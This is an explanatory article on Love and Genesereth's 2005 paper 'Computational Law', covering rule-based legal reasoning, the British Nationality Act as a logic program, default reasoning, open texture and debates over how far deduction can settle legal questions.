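# "Computational Law" by Nathaniel Love and Michael Genesereth (2005)

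## What the 2005 paper proposed, and why then

Computational law is the automation of legal reasoning. A program takes the facts of a situation and a set of rules, and works out what the rules require, permit or forbid. It is part of legal informatics, the wider study of information technology in law, which also includes work such as searching for documents. Love and Genesereth (2005) gave the term a narrower meaning in *Computational Law* and tied it to online commerce, where they thought automated legal reasoning had become practical.

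Nathaniel Love and Michael Genesereth were computer scientists at Stanford University. Genesereth directs the Stanford Logic Group, which works on computational logic, the use of formal logic to program computers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Michael Genesereth*, he also co-founded CommerceNet, a consortium that promoted business over the internet. Stanford Law School's biography *Michael Genesereth* lists both electronic commerce and computational law among the applications of his work on logic, and the 2005 paper combines the two fields.

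Love and Genesereth presented "Computational Law" at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), held in Bologna from 6 to 11 June 2005, according to the conference listing on rankdblp. Bench-Capon, Bex and colleagues write in their history of the field that ICAIL first met in Boston in May 1987 and has met in every odd-numbered year since. The Bologna meeting was therefore the tenth, and everyone there already knew the idea of a computer that reasons about law, but the paper's claim about online commerce was new.

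### Facts, rules and deduction

Suppose a shop sells wine online, and the law where the buyer lives forbids the sale of alcohol to anyone under 21. The order record contains two facts, that the item is a bottle of wine and that the buyer is 19. A fact here is a statement about one particular thing. A rule is a general statement with an "if" part and a "then" part, such as "if an item is alcohol and its buyer is under 21, then the sale is unlawful." The program also needs the rule that wine is alcohol, which is so obvious that no lawyer would write it down.

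A computer can deduce from these that the sale is unlawful. Deduction means drawing the conclusions that must be true if the given facts and rules are true. But if a 19-year-old buyer enters a false date of birth, the computer will validly deduce that the sale is lawful, even though it is not.

### The definition

The definition and argument below come from the paper's three-sentence abstract. Love and Genesereth define computational law as "an approach to automated legal reasoning" that focuses on "semantically rich laws, regulations, contract terms, and business rules" in the context of electronically mediated actions.

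Automated legal reasoning means that the program itself applies the law and reaches a conclusion, whereas a search engine finds the right statute and leaves a lawyer to apply it. Plenty of work at ICAIL offered help closer to the second kind. At the same meeting, Marie-Francine Moens presented a retrieval model for legislation, and Ben Hachey and Claire Grover presented experiments in summarising legal texts. Love and Genesereth listed their paper under knowledge representation and computational logic, and chose no category related to handling text.

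The list of rules is broader than the word "law" suggests. Legislatures pass laws and agencies issue regulations, but the parties to a deal write its contract terms, and a company writes its own business rules, such as whom to give a discount and when to accept a return. The four differ in authority, which matters to a lawyer, but they can be used for deduction in much the same way because each can attach a consequence to a set of conditions. A single online order may fall under all four. The wine shop has to respect the drinking age, the tax regulations, the terms of sale and its own policy on free delivery.

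"Semantically rich" is the vaguest phrase in the definition. It most naturally means that a rule's terms have a stated meaning that a program can use, whereas a simple program can only store and display ordinary prose. A sentence from the body of the paper supports this reading. As quoted by Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), it bases a computational law system on computational logic applied to "the semantic rules as well as the data". If the rules are also in logical form, a program can reason about them as well as with them, for instance by looking for rules that conflict. Ludvigsen and colleagues find two definitions of computational law in use, one that covers only automation and a looser one that covers any application of computational logic to law.

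Electronically mediated actions are things that people do through a computer system, such as placing an order or accepting terms on a website, and they leave a record as they happen. A traffic accident in 2005 left no such record, so a court had to reconstruct it from witnesses and skid marks. The restriction to these actions therefore excludes most of what happens in a courtroom, where the two sides dispute the facts and disagree about which earlier case the present one resembles. Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney had a paper at the same conference on arguing about cases, which belongs to a different line of research. Genesereth later dropped the restriction from the definition, as in *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (Genesereth, 2021).

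### The argument

Set out in steps, the case that Love and Genesereth make runs as follows:

1. The existing software tools for electronic commerce fall short of what businesses, organisations and individuals need when they conduct complex transactions over the web.
2. Online commerce is producing more and more semantic data.
3. Grounded rulesets can refer explicitly to that data.
4. Automated reasoning about law, applied in this setting, can therefore reduce inefficiency, enable transactions, and give individuals "knowledge of how laws affect their behavior".

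Semantic data are data whose fields have a stated meaning that a program can use. An order form with a field for date of birth contains the buyer's age as semantic data. An email in which a customer mentions turning 19 last week also contains the buyer's age, but not as semantic data. A grounded ruleset is a set of rules whose conditions refer explicitly to data that a system already holds. "The buyer is under 21" is grounded once the program knows which field to read and how to compute an age from it. "The seller gave reasonable notice" is not grounded, and no extra field will settle by itself what counts as reasonable. Legal philosophers call this problem open texture.

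Love and Genesereth claim that existing tools were inadequate in 2005 and that semantic data was growing. The complaint about tools is the weaker claim as it stands in the abstract, where they name no tool and no failed transaction. The growth of data is easier to believe, because a web shop cannot take an order without recording the item, price and address in separate fields.

Love and Genesereth present the benefits as predictions, writing that applying automated reasoning to law in this setting "can yield fruitful results". Some of these benefits are harder to achieve than others. A company can reduce inefficiency by checking its own orders against its own policies, without outside help. Enabling transactions requires two parties who trust the same reading of the terms. Telling individuals how the law affects them is the hardest, because someone must first put the law into a form that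 a program can use, and the individual is in no position to do that.

What the paper says about grounded rulesets is partly observation and partly prediction. Love and Genesereth write as though these rulesets were arriving together with the data. This was fair for business rules but mostly a hope for statutes, because legislatures wrote prose in 2005. Somebody had to translate that prose into rules and then match each term to a field in a database.

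These steps require no new method of inference. The paper came when it did because online transactions had made the necessary facts easier to get. Logicians and programmers had long known how to derive conclusions from rules, and a team in the 1980s had even written the British Nationality Act as a logic program. But programs of that generation typically relied on a user to know the facts and type them in as answers to a series of questions, and nobody would do that for a ten-dollar purchase. An online transaction supplies those answers as a by-product. If Love and Genesereth were right, the obstacle had been the effort of gathering facts, and online commerce was now removing it. Tax software fits this account. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the clearest success of computational law so far and attributes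 this partly to the facts already being digital.

### What rule systems for commerce could already do

Working software already supported the argument about business rules six years earlier. Grosof, Labrou and Chan (1999), in *A Declarative Approach to Business Rules in Contracts*, designed a language that let a buyer's program and a seller's program exchange the terms of a deal and interpret them the same way. Benjamin Grosof and Hoi Chan worked at IBM, and Yannis Labrou at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They used "contract" broadly, for any description of goods or services that someone offers or seeks, together with the conditions attached.

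Love and Genesereth started with the logic program, a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives answers. They added a way to handle conflicts between rules, because commercial rules often contradict each other. In their example of a refund policy, one rule gives the buyer the price minus a 10% restocking fee for a return within 30 days, whatever the reason. Another gives the full price for a return within a year if the item is defective. A buyer who returns a defective $200 item after 12 days satisfies both rules, so the program derives refunds of both $180 and $200. People reading the policy can see at once which refund the seller means, but the seller has to tell the program that the rule on defective goods takes priority when both apply.

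Grosof and colleagues called such rule sets courteous logic programs. To resolve conflicts, the program first collects a candidate conclusion from every rule whose conditions hold. Separate statements specify which conclusions are incompatible; for example, a refund cannot be both 90% and 100% of the price. The program discards a candidate if a higher-priority rule produced an incompatible one. It then accepts the remaining candidates, except any that are incompatible with each other.

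Another of their examples shows why that last provision matters. A parts supplier requires 14 days' notice for an order from a preferred customer, 30 days' notice for a minor part, and only 2 days' notice when a preferred customer wants to reduce an order for an item that is on backlog. The 2-day rule has priority over the 14-day rule, but the supplier has not ranked the 30-day rule against either. When a preferred customer orders a minor part, the program therefore gives no notice period. Even if all three rules apply, the 2-day rule overrides only the 14-day rule, and the 2-day and 30-day rules block each other. Grosof and colleagues regard such gaps as normal where rules accumulate over time or come from several authors. Their software makes it simple to detect the gap and raise an alarm, which is better than confidently giving a wrong answer.

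With enough priorities among them, the rules give a definite answer in every case. In the paper's example, an imaginary bookstore gives 5% off to loyal customers and to holders of its charge card, 10% off to big spenders and to members of its Platinum Club, and nothing to anyone who paid late in the past year. The rule for big spenders outranks all the others, and the late-payment rule outranks the remaining three. So a Platinum member who paid late pays full price, while a big spender who paid late still gets 10% off.

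Priorities of this kind are clearly useful in law. Grosof and colleagues expected them to depend on how specific a rule is, how recent it is and how much authority it has. Lawyers rank conflicting provisions on the same three grounds, which they express in Latin maxims.

Grosof and colleagues saw the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a language for passing knowledge between different programs, as their most serious rival. Genesereth wrote KIF, according to the profile *Michael Genesereth* on the book site Literal. KIF rests on classical logic, in which a new premise never removes an old conclusion. This suits mathematics but makes exceptions clumsy. A seller stating the refund policy this way must write into the 30-day rule that it applies only if the item is not defective, and must amend the old rules for each new exception. In a courteous logic program, the seller adds the exception,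 gives it a higher priority and leaves the old rules unchanged.

The other objection was speed. Under restrictions that practical rule sets commonly meet, such as a limit on the number of variables in each rule, a computer can work through a logic program in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size. Under the same restrictions, classical logic is co-NP-hard, so the worst cases can take too long to be practical. Grosof and colleagues preserved the speed of logic programs by writing a compiler that turns a courteous program into an ordinary one. Compilation time grows at worst with the cube of the program's size, and is often close to linear.

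They also encoded the rules in XML, the standard format for structured documents on the web, so that firms with different rule software could exchange them. IBM released a free prototype, CommonRules, in July 1999, with sample translators to several existing rule systems. The prototype showed that such a system could be built, but not that merchants wanted it. It also left one of their own requirements unmet. The program could conclude that a buyer was owed $200, but the language had no way yet to attach the procedure that would pay the money.

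The work of Grosof and colleagues gives Love and Genesereth considerable support on data and grounding. The conditions in the supplier's rules refer to purchase orders and a list of preferred customers, which a supplier's database would hold anyway. Grosof and colleagues also noted that many XML vocabularies for particular trades already existed, and they expected many more within a few years. The 2005 argument depends on growth of this kind in semantic data.

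But all of their examples are business rules or contract terms. The seller who writes "if the item is defective" also designs the return form, and can decide that an item is defective when the customer ticks the box marked "defective". A legislature that writes a consumer-protection statute has no such control over the form, and a court may disagree with what the customer ticked. Love and Genesereth put laws and regulations on the same list as refund policies, which went beyond anything the commercial rule systems of 1999 had demonstrated.

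## How a computer derives legal conclusions from facts and rules

The wine shop's program needed only a couple of steps to reach its conclusion. For a slightly longer derivation, Genesereth (2015), in *Computational Law: The Cop in the Backseat*, uses a small office. The example comes from this essay, which Genesereth wrote alone ten years after the paper with Love. The company in it has a rule that no manager may share an office with a direct subordinate. John manages Ken and Kat. John and Ken are in office 22, and Jill and Kat are in office 24. In simple logical notation, the facts are:

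```
manages(john, ken)     office(john, 22)     office(jill, 24)
manages(john, kat)     office(ken, 22)      office(kat, 24)
```

The word before the brackets names a relation, and the words inside name the things it relates. Two rules go with these facts. One defines "officemate" and the other states the prohibition:

```
officemate(X, Y)  if  office(X, Z) and office(Y, Z) and X ≠ Y
illegal(X, Y)     if  manages(X, Y) and officemate(X, Y)
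```

The capital letters are variables. X can stand for anybody, but it must stand for the same person throughout a rule. Without the condition X ≠ Y, John would be his own officemate. In Genesereth's version of the prohibition, the conclusion is only "that is illegal." Including X and Y in the conclusion also lets the company see which two people to separate.

### Checking, planning and testing for conflict

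Compliance checking means working out whether a given situation or action breaks a given set of rules. Here it takes three steps:

1. Let X be John, Y be Ken and Z be office 22. The facts put both men in office 22, and they are different people.
2. All the conditions of the officemate rule therefore hold, which gives officemate(john, ken).
3. The facts also include manages(john, ken), so both conditions of the prohibition hold, which gives illegal(john, ken).

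The program tries every other combination of people in the same way and finds nothing more. Jill and Kat share an office, but Jill does not manage Kat, and John manages Kat but sits in a different office.

Genesereth also lists Jill as the manager of Mark and Mike, but lists no office for either of them. The text above the list puts Mike in office 24 with Jill, which would be a second violation. A program working from the list would miss it, so a compliance checker may find no violation simply because a fact is missing.

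Legal planning uses the same rules to find an arrangement that obeys them. The program now treats the office assignments as unknown and works backwards from the requirement that they break no rule. John cannot share with Ken or Kat, so if John is in 22, they must both be in 24. Jill manages neither of them and could go in either office, but if each office holds two people, she has to join John. The resulting plan puts John and Jill in 22 and Ken and Kat in 24.

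The solution printed in the essay is wrong. It repeats the starting arrangement line for line, presumably by mistake, so John and Ken are still together in office 22 and the three steps above lead to the same violation. Jill and Ken have to swap places.

Planning is harder than checking because, as Genesereth notes, the program must consider many possibilities. Four people and two offices allow only 16 arrangements, which a computer can try one by one. For 100 people and 50 offices, the number of arrangements has 170 digits. A practical planner therefore abandons a partial arrangement as soon as it breaks a rule. For example, if John and Ken can't both be in office 22, the planner rejects any arrangement that puts them there before assigning offices to everyone else.

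A company can also test its rules for conflict before anyone moves in. In Genesereth's example, the company houses all its "skunkworks" personnel in a common room, a skunkworks being a small team set apart for a special project. Every project has a manager and subordinates, and managers may not share an office with subordinates. A human reader sees the clash immediately, but a program needs more premises than Genesereth prints. The full list is:

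1. Every project has a manager and at least one direct subordinate of that manager.
2. No manager may share an office with a direct subordinate.
3. All skunkworks personnel must be in one common room.
4. The skunkworks is a project.
5. The manager and subordinates of a project belong to its personnel.
6. A common room counts as an office.
7. Nobody is their own subordinate.

Premises 1 and 4 imply that the skunkworks has a manager, M, and a subordinate, S. M and S are in the same room by premises 3 and 5, and that room is an office by premise 6. They are different people by premise 7, so they are officemates, which premise 2 forbids. The derivation uses no facts about who sits where, so no seating plan can resolve the contradiction. But the contradiction depends on premise 6, so a company that did not count a workshop as an office could keep both rules. Otherwise, it has to write an exception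 or rank one rule above the other, as the seller did with the refund policy.

### What an online order can answer

The office example is easy because the company knows where everyone sits. An online order is a mixed case. Imagine a law, made up for this illustration, under which a buyer who cancels within 14 days of delivery gets a full refund, provided that the seller did not make the item to order and the buyer took reasonable care of it:

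```
refund_due(O)  if  delivered(O, D1) and cancelled(O, D2)
                   and D2 is at most 14 days after D1
                   and not made_to_order(O)
                   and reasonable_care(O)
```

A buyer receives a kettle on 3 March and cancels nine days later, on 12 March. The shop already holds both dates, in the courier's record and the cancellation form. Its catalogue marks items made to order, and this kettle has no such mark. No field in the order shows whether the buyer took reasonable care of the kettle, but the program can still conclude that the shop owes a refund if the buyer did.

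The program treats the condition "not made to order" as met only because it found no mark in the catalogue. Nobody recorded that the kettle was a standard one, so if an employee forgot to mark an engraved kettle, the program will get the answer wrong. Statutes rely on missing information in much the same way, and this caused the most trouble for the best-known attempt to turn a statute into a program.

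### The British Nationality Act as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of a real statute into rules of this kind. They worked at Imperial College London and used Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The 1981 Act, which came into effect on 1 January 1983, suited the experiment because it was fairly self-contained and the courts had not yet interpreted it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The complete translation had about 500 rules. By December a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory could run about 150 of them, which covered the ways of acquiring citizenship.

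Under the Act's opening clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement (the date the Act took effect) is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. Slightly simplified, it becomes:

```
acquires(X, D, s1.1)  if  born_in_uk(X) and birth_date(X, D)
                          and D is on or after commencement
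                          and parent(Y, X) and qualifies(Y, D)
qualifies(Y, D)       if  british_citizen(Y, D)
qualifies(Y, D)       if  settled_in_uk(Y, D)
```

The "or" in the statute becomes two rules. Other rules add what the drafters took for granted, for instance that a mother is a parent. Under another rule, a person who has acquired citizenship is a citizen on any later date, as long as they are alive and have not lost it.

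Prolog starts from a question and searches for rules that could answer it. In the team's example, the question is whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The user enters that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that his father is William. The program must then check whether William was a citizen on the day Peter was born, so it applies the Act's rules to him too. William was born in 1952, so the opening clause does not make him a citizen. But the user confirms that on 31 December 1982 William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in Britain, and section 11 made such people British citizens at commencement. Peter was therefore a citizen too. The user can type "how" to see the rules behind the answer, or "why" to see the purpose of a question.

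Where the Act uses a vague phrase such as "good character", the program can give a qualified answer, as with the kettle. It can conclude that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, a 2022 assessment by a research project on computational law, points out that users left to interpret such phrases may read them differently from courts and tribunals, which alone can settle what they mean.

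Sergot and colleagues could not write the rules in one pass through the Act. They started with a simple relation, "Y is a parent of X". Then they reached section 50, under which a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and section 47, under which a child becomes legitimate if the parents later marry. Whether a man is a parent therefore depends on the date, so the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents. They compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A computer can prove what follows from the axioms, but there is no equally rigorous way to show that the axioms match the Act.

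In January 1984 the team demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act, and the discussion turned to using such programs in drafting legislation. Legislators could derive the consequences of a bill before it became law, much as the company can discover the skunkworks problem before assigning rooms.

### "Unless the contrary is shown"

Genesereth picks out three kinds of provision in the Act that do not fit simple if-then rules. Some depend on what an official believes, some hold "unless the contrary is shown", and some refer to other parts of the law.

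Section 1(2) presumes, "unless the contrary is shown", that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. On that presumption, the child is a citizen, like Peter.

Prolog handles "not" in a simple way, by accepting "not Q" when every attempt to show Q fails. Logicians call this negation as failure. The conclusion that the kettle was a standard one relied on it. Negation as failure is safe only under a closed-world assumption, which is that whatever the program cannot show to be true is false. This assumption is often reasonable for ordinary exceptions. Section 11, which made William a citizen, has an exception that itself has an exception, and the team handled both with negation as failure.

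Negation as failure gave the wrong result for the abandoned child. The team's first version required, among other things, that it is *not* the case that the child was *not* born to a qualifying parent. In classical logic the two negations cancel, so someone would have to prove that a parent qualified, which nobody can do for an abandoned child. With negation as failure in both places, the program looks for a qualifying parent, finds none, and concludes that the child was not born to one. It then refuses citizenship, the opposite of what the Act intends.

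The two negations need different readings. The inner one must mean that somebody has actually shown that neither parent qualified, and the outer one that nobody has done so. Sergot and colleagues got this effect by turning "the contrary" into something that the program could look for directly:

```
acquires(X, D, s1.2)  if  found_abandoned_in_uk(X, D)
                          and D is on or after commencement
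                          and not contrary_shown(X)
```

The contrary is shown if the child was born abroad or before commencement, or if both parents are known and neither qualified. If either parent is unknown, the program cannot show that neither qualified, so the child is a citizen unless there is evidence that the child was born abroad or before commencement. The program relies on the user to establish that a known parent did not qualify, because fully defining "not a British citizen" would have meant working through every route to citizenship in the Act. The team called this "not entirely satisfactory" but good enough for most practical purposes.

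This is default reasoning: the program draws a conclusion because nothing known contradicts it, and withdraws it if something later does. If the police identify both parents when the child is three, and neither was a citizen or settled, the program no longer concludes that the child is British. Classical logic, the basis of KIF, does not allow such a withdrawal. Bench-Capon and colleagues recall that a panel at the first ICAIL, in 1987, still presented classical logic and systems that can withdraw conclusions as competitors. Default reasoning also does not settle what should happen to the child. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for this case, which its drafters had apparently not foreseen.

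Later languages express such defaults more directly. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language for statutes, built on default logic. The basic rule of default logic has three parts, written *a* : *b* / *c*. If *a* holds and *b* is consistent with the known facts, then *c* follows. For the abandoned child, *a* is that someone found the newborn in the United Kingdom, and *b* and *c* are both that the child was born there to a qualifying parent. Catala adds priorities between defaults, much as Grosof and colleagues did for refund policies. *CUTECat* (2024) applies the same pattern to the automated testing of legal programs, with a simplified income tax as its example. If exactly one exception to a default produces a value, the program uses that value.

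Another solution is to give the program two kinds of "not". *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) distinguishes having no evidence that a pupil comes from a large family from having evidence that the pupil does not. If it is unclear whether the family's documents are valid, the program can work through both possibilities, which is more cautious than assuming one. *XAI-LAW* (2026) argues that Prolog handles exceptions and defaults too poorly for legal work, and recommends answer set programming, a relative of Prolog that computes whole sets of conclusions consistent with the rules. It applies this method to articles of the Italian penal code.

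### Officials' beliefs and references to other sections

Some provisions of the Act apply only if "the Secretary of State is satisfied that" something is true. The Secretary of State, a government minister, may be satisfied of something false, so the program cannot treat the minister's belief as equivalent to the fact. In 1986 the team mostly avoided this difficulty. For example, section 3(4) lets the minister extend a time limit from twelve months to six years if the minister "thinks fit". The team wrote one rule for the normal limit and another for the longer one, with the minister's decision as an extra condition. The program takes as input whether the minister has made that decision, so it does not need to predict it.

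Three years later Robert Kowalski, a member of the 1986 team, showed in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* how easily a program can misrepresent such a provision. Under section 40, the minister must not deprive anyone of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. Suppose this is written as the rule that if the minister deprives X of citizenship, then the minister is satisfied about X. When a user enters that the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, the program deduces that the minister was satisfied, so the provision places no limit on the minister.

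Kowalski instead treats the provision as an integrity constraint, a statement that the data must never violate. Deprivation without the required belief then counts as a breach. Adding the minister's belief as a condition to each rule that permits deprivation has the same effect in an ordinary logic program.

A program can also represent the content of the belief. In *Logical English for Legal Applications*, Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo (2021) describe a language that reads like English but translates into Prolog. It lets one sentence contain another after the word "that", as in "Alice says that Mary says that John is the father of Alice". They use this construction for notices, permissions and obligations in financial contracts. It would work equally well for "is satisfied that", though someone would still have to tell the program what the minister believes.

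Handling references to other sections partly involves recording which rule led to a conclusion. For example, section 1(3) gives certain children a right to register as citizens if they are not already citizens "by virtue of" the two subsections before it. The program therefore has to record how each person became a citizen, not only that they did, so the rules above carry the labels s1.1 and s1.2.

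A reference is much harder to write as rules when it also changes the provision it refers to. One clause covers people who would have become citizens by descent but for having died. Sergot and colleagues wrote one set of rules for people alive at commencement and another for people who had died before it but otherwise met the conditions. They found this "extremely tedious", and it required them to spell out all the conditions, which the drafters had chosen the phrase to avoid.

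### Have these problems been solved?

Genesereth writes that these problems "have largely been addressed" since 1986 and that well-understood extensions can handle them. He is right about defaults, since default logic and answer set programming express "unless the contrary is shown" directly, without the workaround the 1986 team needed. For beliefs and cross-references, he is right about the notation, since a program can now represent sentences about other sentences and about sections of an Act.

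Some provisions still cannot become rules with a positive conclusion, because they concern how the Act fits into the legal system around it. Kowalski gives the example of section 44, under which the minister need not give reasons for certain decisions, and nothing in the section affects the courts' power to hear cases about people's rights under the Act. Such provisions can be constraints, but they do not help determine whether Peter is a citizen.

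Genesereth's claim leaves out the larger difficulty, which is that someone must still translate a provision into a notation that can express it. Kowalski and colleagues expected writing readable Logical English to remain difficult even with better editing tools, which they did not yet have.

Language models can now do some of this work, with mixed results. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had a model translate traffic rules into Prolog. It got 60% of the rules right when translating directly and 55% when translating into Logical English first. The best method reached 75%, using a prompt that guided the model to work out who does what, fill in what the rule leaves unstated, and only then write the logic. That still leaves one rule in four wrong, and a program that reasons validly from a wrong rule can reach a wrong legal conclusion.

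It is also unsafe to skip the translation and have a language model apply the statute directly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on the British Nationality Act and found that they fail on chains of exceptions, where an exception defeats a rule unless something else overrides the exception. Section 11 has this form, and Sergot and colleagues had a working Prolog version of it in 1983.

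## Legal questions that deduction from written rules cannot settle

Even a perfect translation of a statute leaves some legal questions open. Genesereth gives the example of a municipal regulation that reads "No vehicles in the park". A car is a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle, a skateboard, a pushchair or a horse is one. It is also unclear how far the park extends upward, since a helicopter hovering ten feet above the grass may be in the park, while one crossing at a hundred feet may not be.

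### "No vehicles in the park"

The example comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) recounts his view that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt", where a judge has to use discretion. An ambulance raises another kind of doubt, because it is plainly a vehicle but the town probably did not mean to keep it out. A definition helps only up to a point. If the town defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the rule would admit horse-drawn carts and exclude electric wheelchairs.

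In reply, Genesereth proposes that computers not decide such questions. Either a person judges whether the open-textured terms apply when entering the data, or developers avoid areas of law with many such terms.

Once a warden has entered that a pushchair is a vehicle and that it is in the park, the program only has to conclude that it breaks the park's rule against vehicles. The program has much more to do with the British Nationality Act, where a user makes one judgement about good character and the program works through births, dates, parents and exceptions.

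Many provisions fall between the two. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) presents a program for a Dutch rule that lets the administrator of a bankruptcy cancel transactions that harmed the creditors. In its example, a director buys the company car months before the bankruptcy and sets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company. The program needs two dates and thirteen yes-or-no answers. Ten of those answers come from comparing the facts with earlier judgments, including whether the sale was voluntary and whether the director should have known that creditors would lose out. The program then combines the answers and checks whether the sale took place within a year of the bankruptcy, in which case the law may presume that the director knew. This is useful, but the parties are more likely to disagree about the ten answers that depend on earlier judgments.

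The reply also weakens the 2005 argument, which relied on online transactions to supply the facts. When a judgement is left to a person, the system again depends on someone who may have an interest in the answer. The buyer of the kettle, for example, will probably say that they took reasonable care of it. Computational law could avoid this problem by staying out of fields with vague rules, but that would exclude much of consumer law.

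### When the rules run out

Genesereth also quotes the computer scientist Edwina Rissland, who denied that legal reasoning consists of "simply applying rules to facts via modus ponens". Modus ponens is the step from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". The office example used little else, but lawyers also dispute which rule applies and what the facts are, and they settle many cases by comparing them with earlier ones.

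*AI and Law*, a 2003 survey of the field by Rissland, Ashley and Loui, credits Anne Gardner with asking, in her 1984 Stanford dissertation, what a program should do "when the rules run out". This happens when a rule contains a term that no further rule defines. A program can replace "officemate" with its definition and arrive at plain facts about who sits where. But if a rule bans vehicles from a park and the program replaces "vehicle" with "means of transport on wheels", it next needs a rule for "means of transport". Eventually the definitions stop, and a person has to look at the object in the park and decide whether it is a vehicle.

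Gardner's program analysed law-school exam questions about whether two parties had made a contract. When it had no more rules to apply, it compared the facts with typical examples. In *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*, Gardner (1983) describes the program as separating the questions it could resolve from those that "competent lawyers could argue either way".

Later programs generated arguments from real precedents. Rissland and David Skalak built one, CABARET, for the American tax deduction for a home office. If a taxpayer met all but one of the conditions, CABARET searched for cases that supported arguing that the taxpayer had met the last one too, or that it was not necessary. A purely deductive program would have found only that the rule did not apply.

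Genesereth concedes that computational law "simply cannot be applied" where a case calls for reasoning by analogy or induction. But he adds that courts have sometimes made so many rulings that together they amount to firm rules. A program can then apply both the statute and the rulings.

Heydari and Leowald explain how this could happen, using the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle. Its reason was that a moped has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, and it gave this more weight than the fact that people ride mopeds for recreation. The court has thereby ranked one reason above another, which affects later cases:

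- A motorised scooter presents the same danger and the same recreational use, so the next court must count it as a vehicle.
- A child's tricycle is recreational and slow. It gives no reason for a ban, so the court must not count it as a vehicle.
- An ambulance has an emergency function, which no court has yet weighed. The court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

Heydari and Leowald conclude that open texture shrinks as precedents accumulate, but this holds only if courts can rank existing reasons faster than new ones arise. For example, a town that has decided how a rule applies to mopeds and scooters still has to decide how it applies to delivery robots.

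Turning a precedent into a rule also requires agreement on what the earlier decision stood for. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Introducing the Logic and Law Corner* (2007), warn that turning precedents into rules is not enough, because a new case rarely matches an old one exactly and a decision can be stated at several levels of abstraction. The moped ruling could become a rule about mopeds, about anything with a motor, or about anything fast enough to hurt a pedestrian. The second rule would ban a slow electric wheelchair, and the third a racing bicycle. Genesereth's reply is therefore sound for questions that courts have answered many times in much the same form, and he claims only that this is "sometimes the case".

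### Formalism, realism and official choice

Even a settled rule helps only if courts apply it as written. Genesereth acknowledges that computational law is close to legal formalism, the view that written rules settle cases and that a judge's task is to apply them. Formalists assume that lawmakers have already put all the relevant considerations of policy and fairness into the law. Legal realists reply that judges bring in such considerations themselves. Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom Heydari and Leowald cite for this view, wrote in 1881 that "the felt necessities of the time" had done more than logic to shape the law. A formalist judge would fine the ambulance driver and leave the town to amend its regulation, but a realist would expect most judges to find some reason to let the driver off.

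Genesereth expects computational law to suit civil law countries best, because courts there take the written codes more or less literally. He thinks it is less suited to common law countries, where judges develop the law through their decisions. But common law countries also have many "categorical statutes" that leave judges little discretion, such as building codes, export restrictions and workplace safety rules. He suggests that regulators may write more such statutes once the technology is established.

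Whether deduction from written rules can settle a legal question seems to depend more on the type of statute than on whether the country has a civil or common law system. The Netherlands is a civil law country, yet nobody can apply its bankruptcy rule without reading earlier judgments. The British Nationality Act suited logic programming well, even though it comes from the birthplace of the common law.

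*The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (Surden 2011) offers a better explanation. Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, had held a fellowship at Stanford and thanks Genesereth for inspiring the work. He argues that some areas of law have determinate outcomes, meaning outcomes that people can predict before an official decides, and others do not, so it makes little sense to ask whether law in general is determinate. Outcomes are harder to predict when officials have more choices, such as which law governs a case, how to read it, whether to make an exception and whether to reopen an earlier decision. Realists and other critics had identified these choices to show how uncertain law is, and Surden uses their work to find the areas where the choices are missing.

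Personal income tax is the main example. The statutes, regulations and official interpretations are known in advance, and officials rarely go beyond them. The IRS routinely accepts what programs such as TurboTax calculate. If officials often looked past the tax code to some broader principle, its results would be much less certain. Predictability therefore depends on officials' restraint as well as on clear wording.

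Constitutional law is at the other extreme. In a study that Surden cites, legal experts correctly predicted only 59% of the US Supreme Court's decisions. A statistical model predicted 75% correctly, but it forecast what the judges would do rather than deducing the answer from the law.

Surden regards determinacy as necessary but not sufficient for automation. Lawmakers can increase it with "meta-rules", which are rules about other rules. For instance, a town could list the exceptions to its ban on vehicles and forbid wardens to make others. Surden warns that such limits can reduce flexibility and fairness, and does not recommend them everywhere.

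### What encoding does to legal protection

Officials' discretion makes a program's answer less certain, but it can also protect the person the decision affects. Laurence Diver argues this in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, written for COHUBICOL, the research project that assessed the British Nationality Act program. Diver contrasts legalism, where people only obey rules that come from above, with legality, where they can also argue about what a rule ought to mean in their own case and whoever applies it must give reasons.

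Written text allows this argument because somebody has to read the rule and decide to act on it, and somebody else can object. Code immediately applies the interpretation its programmer chose. Diver objects that this gives programmers the courts' power to settle what a law means. If the government employs the programmers, it ends up interpreting the rules it enforces.

Diver's main example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that the government runs largely through software. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the software departed from the legislation in several respects. The system also prevented staff from working around its mistakes, for instance by accepting a claim earlier than usual where fairness required it. As a result, people who badly needed the law's protection went without it. But the charity thought better design could have avoided some of these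 problems, so the example is stronger evidence against this system than against encoding law at all.

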